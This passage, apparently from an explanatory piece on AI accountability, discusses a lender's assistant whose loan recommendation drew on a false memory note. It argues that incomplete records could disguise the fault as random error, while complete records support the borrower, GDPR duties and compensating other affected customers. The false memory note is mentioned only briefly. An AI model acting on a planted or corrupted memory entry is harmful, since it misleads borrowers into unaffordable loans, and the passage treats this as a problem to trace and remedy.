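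Partial records can also mislead. If the lender rebuilt the input from the loan file, the memory note would be missing, and about one replay in twenty would return "proceed". The lender might then tell the ombudsman that the borrower had been affected by a rare random error, and fail to remove similar false notes from other customers' records.

Complete records would prove the borrower's case against the lender. But having no records can itself be a breach, because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully. Complete records also let the lender find every application that drew on a false note and compensate those borrowers. Without records, the lender would struggle to answer any other borrower who blamed the assistant for an unaffordable loan, even if no fault had affected that borrower's recommendation.
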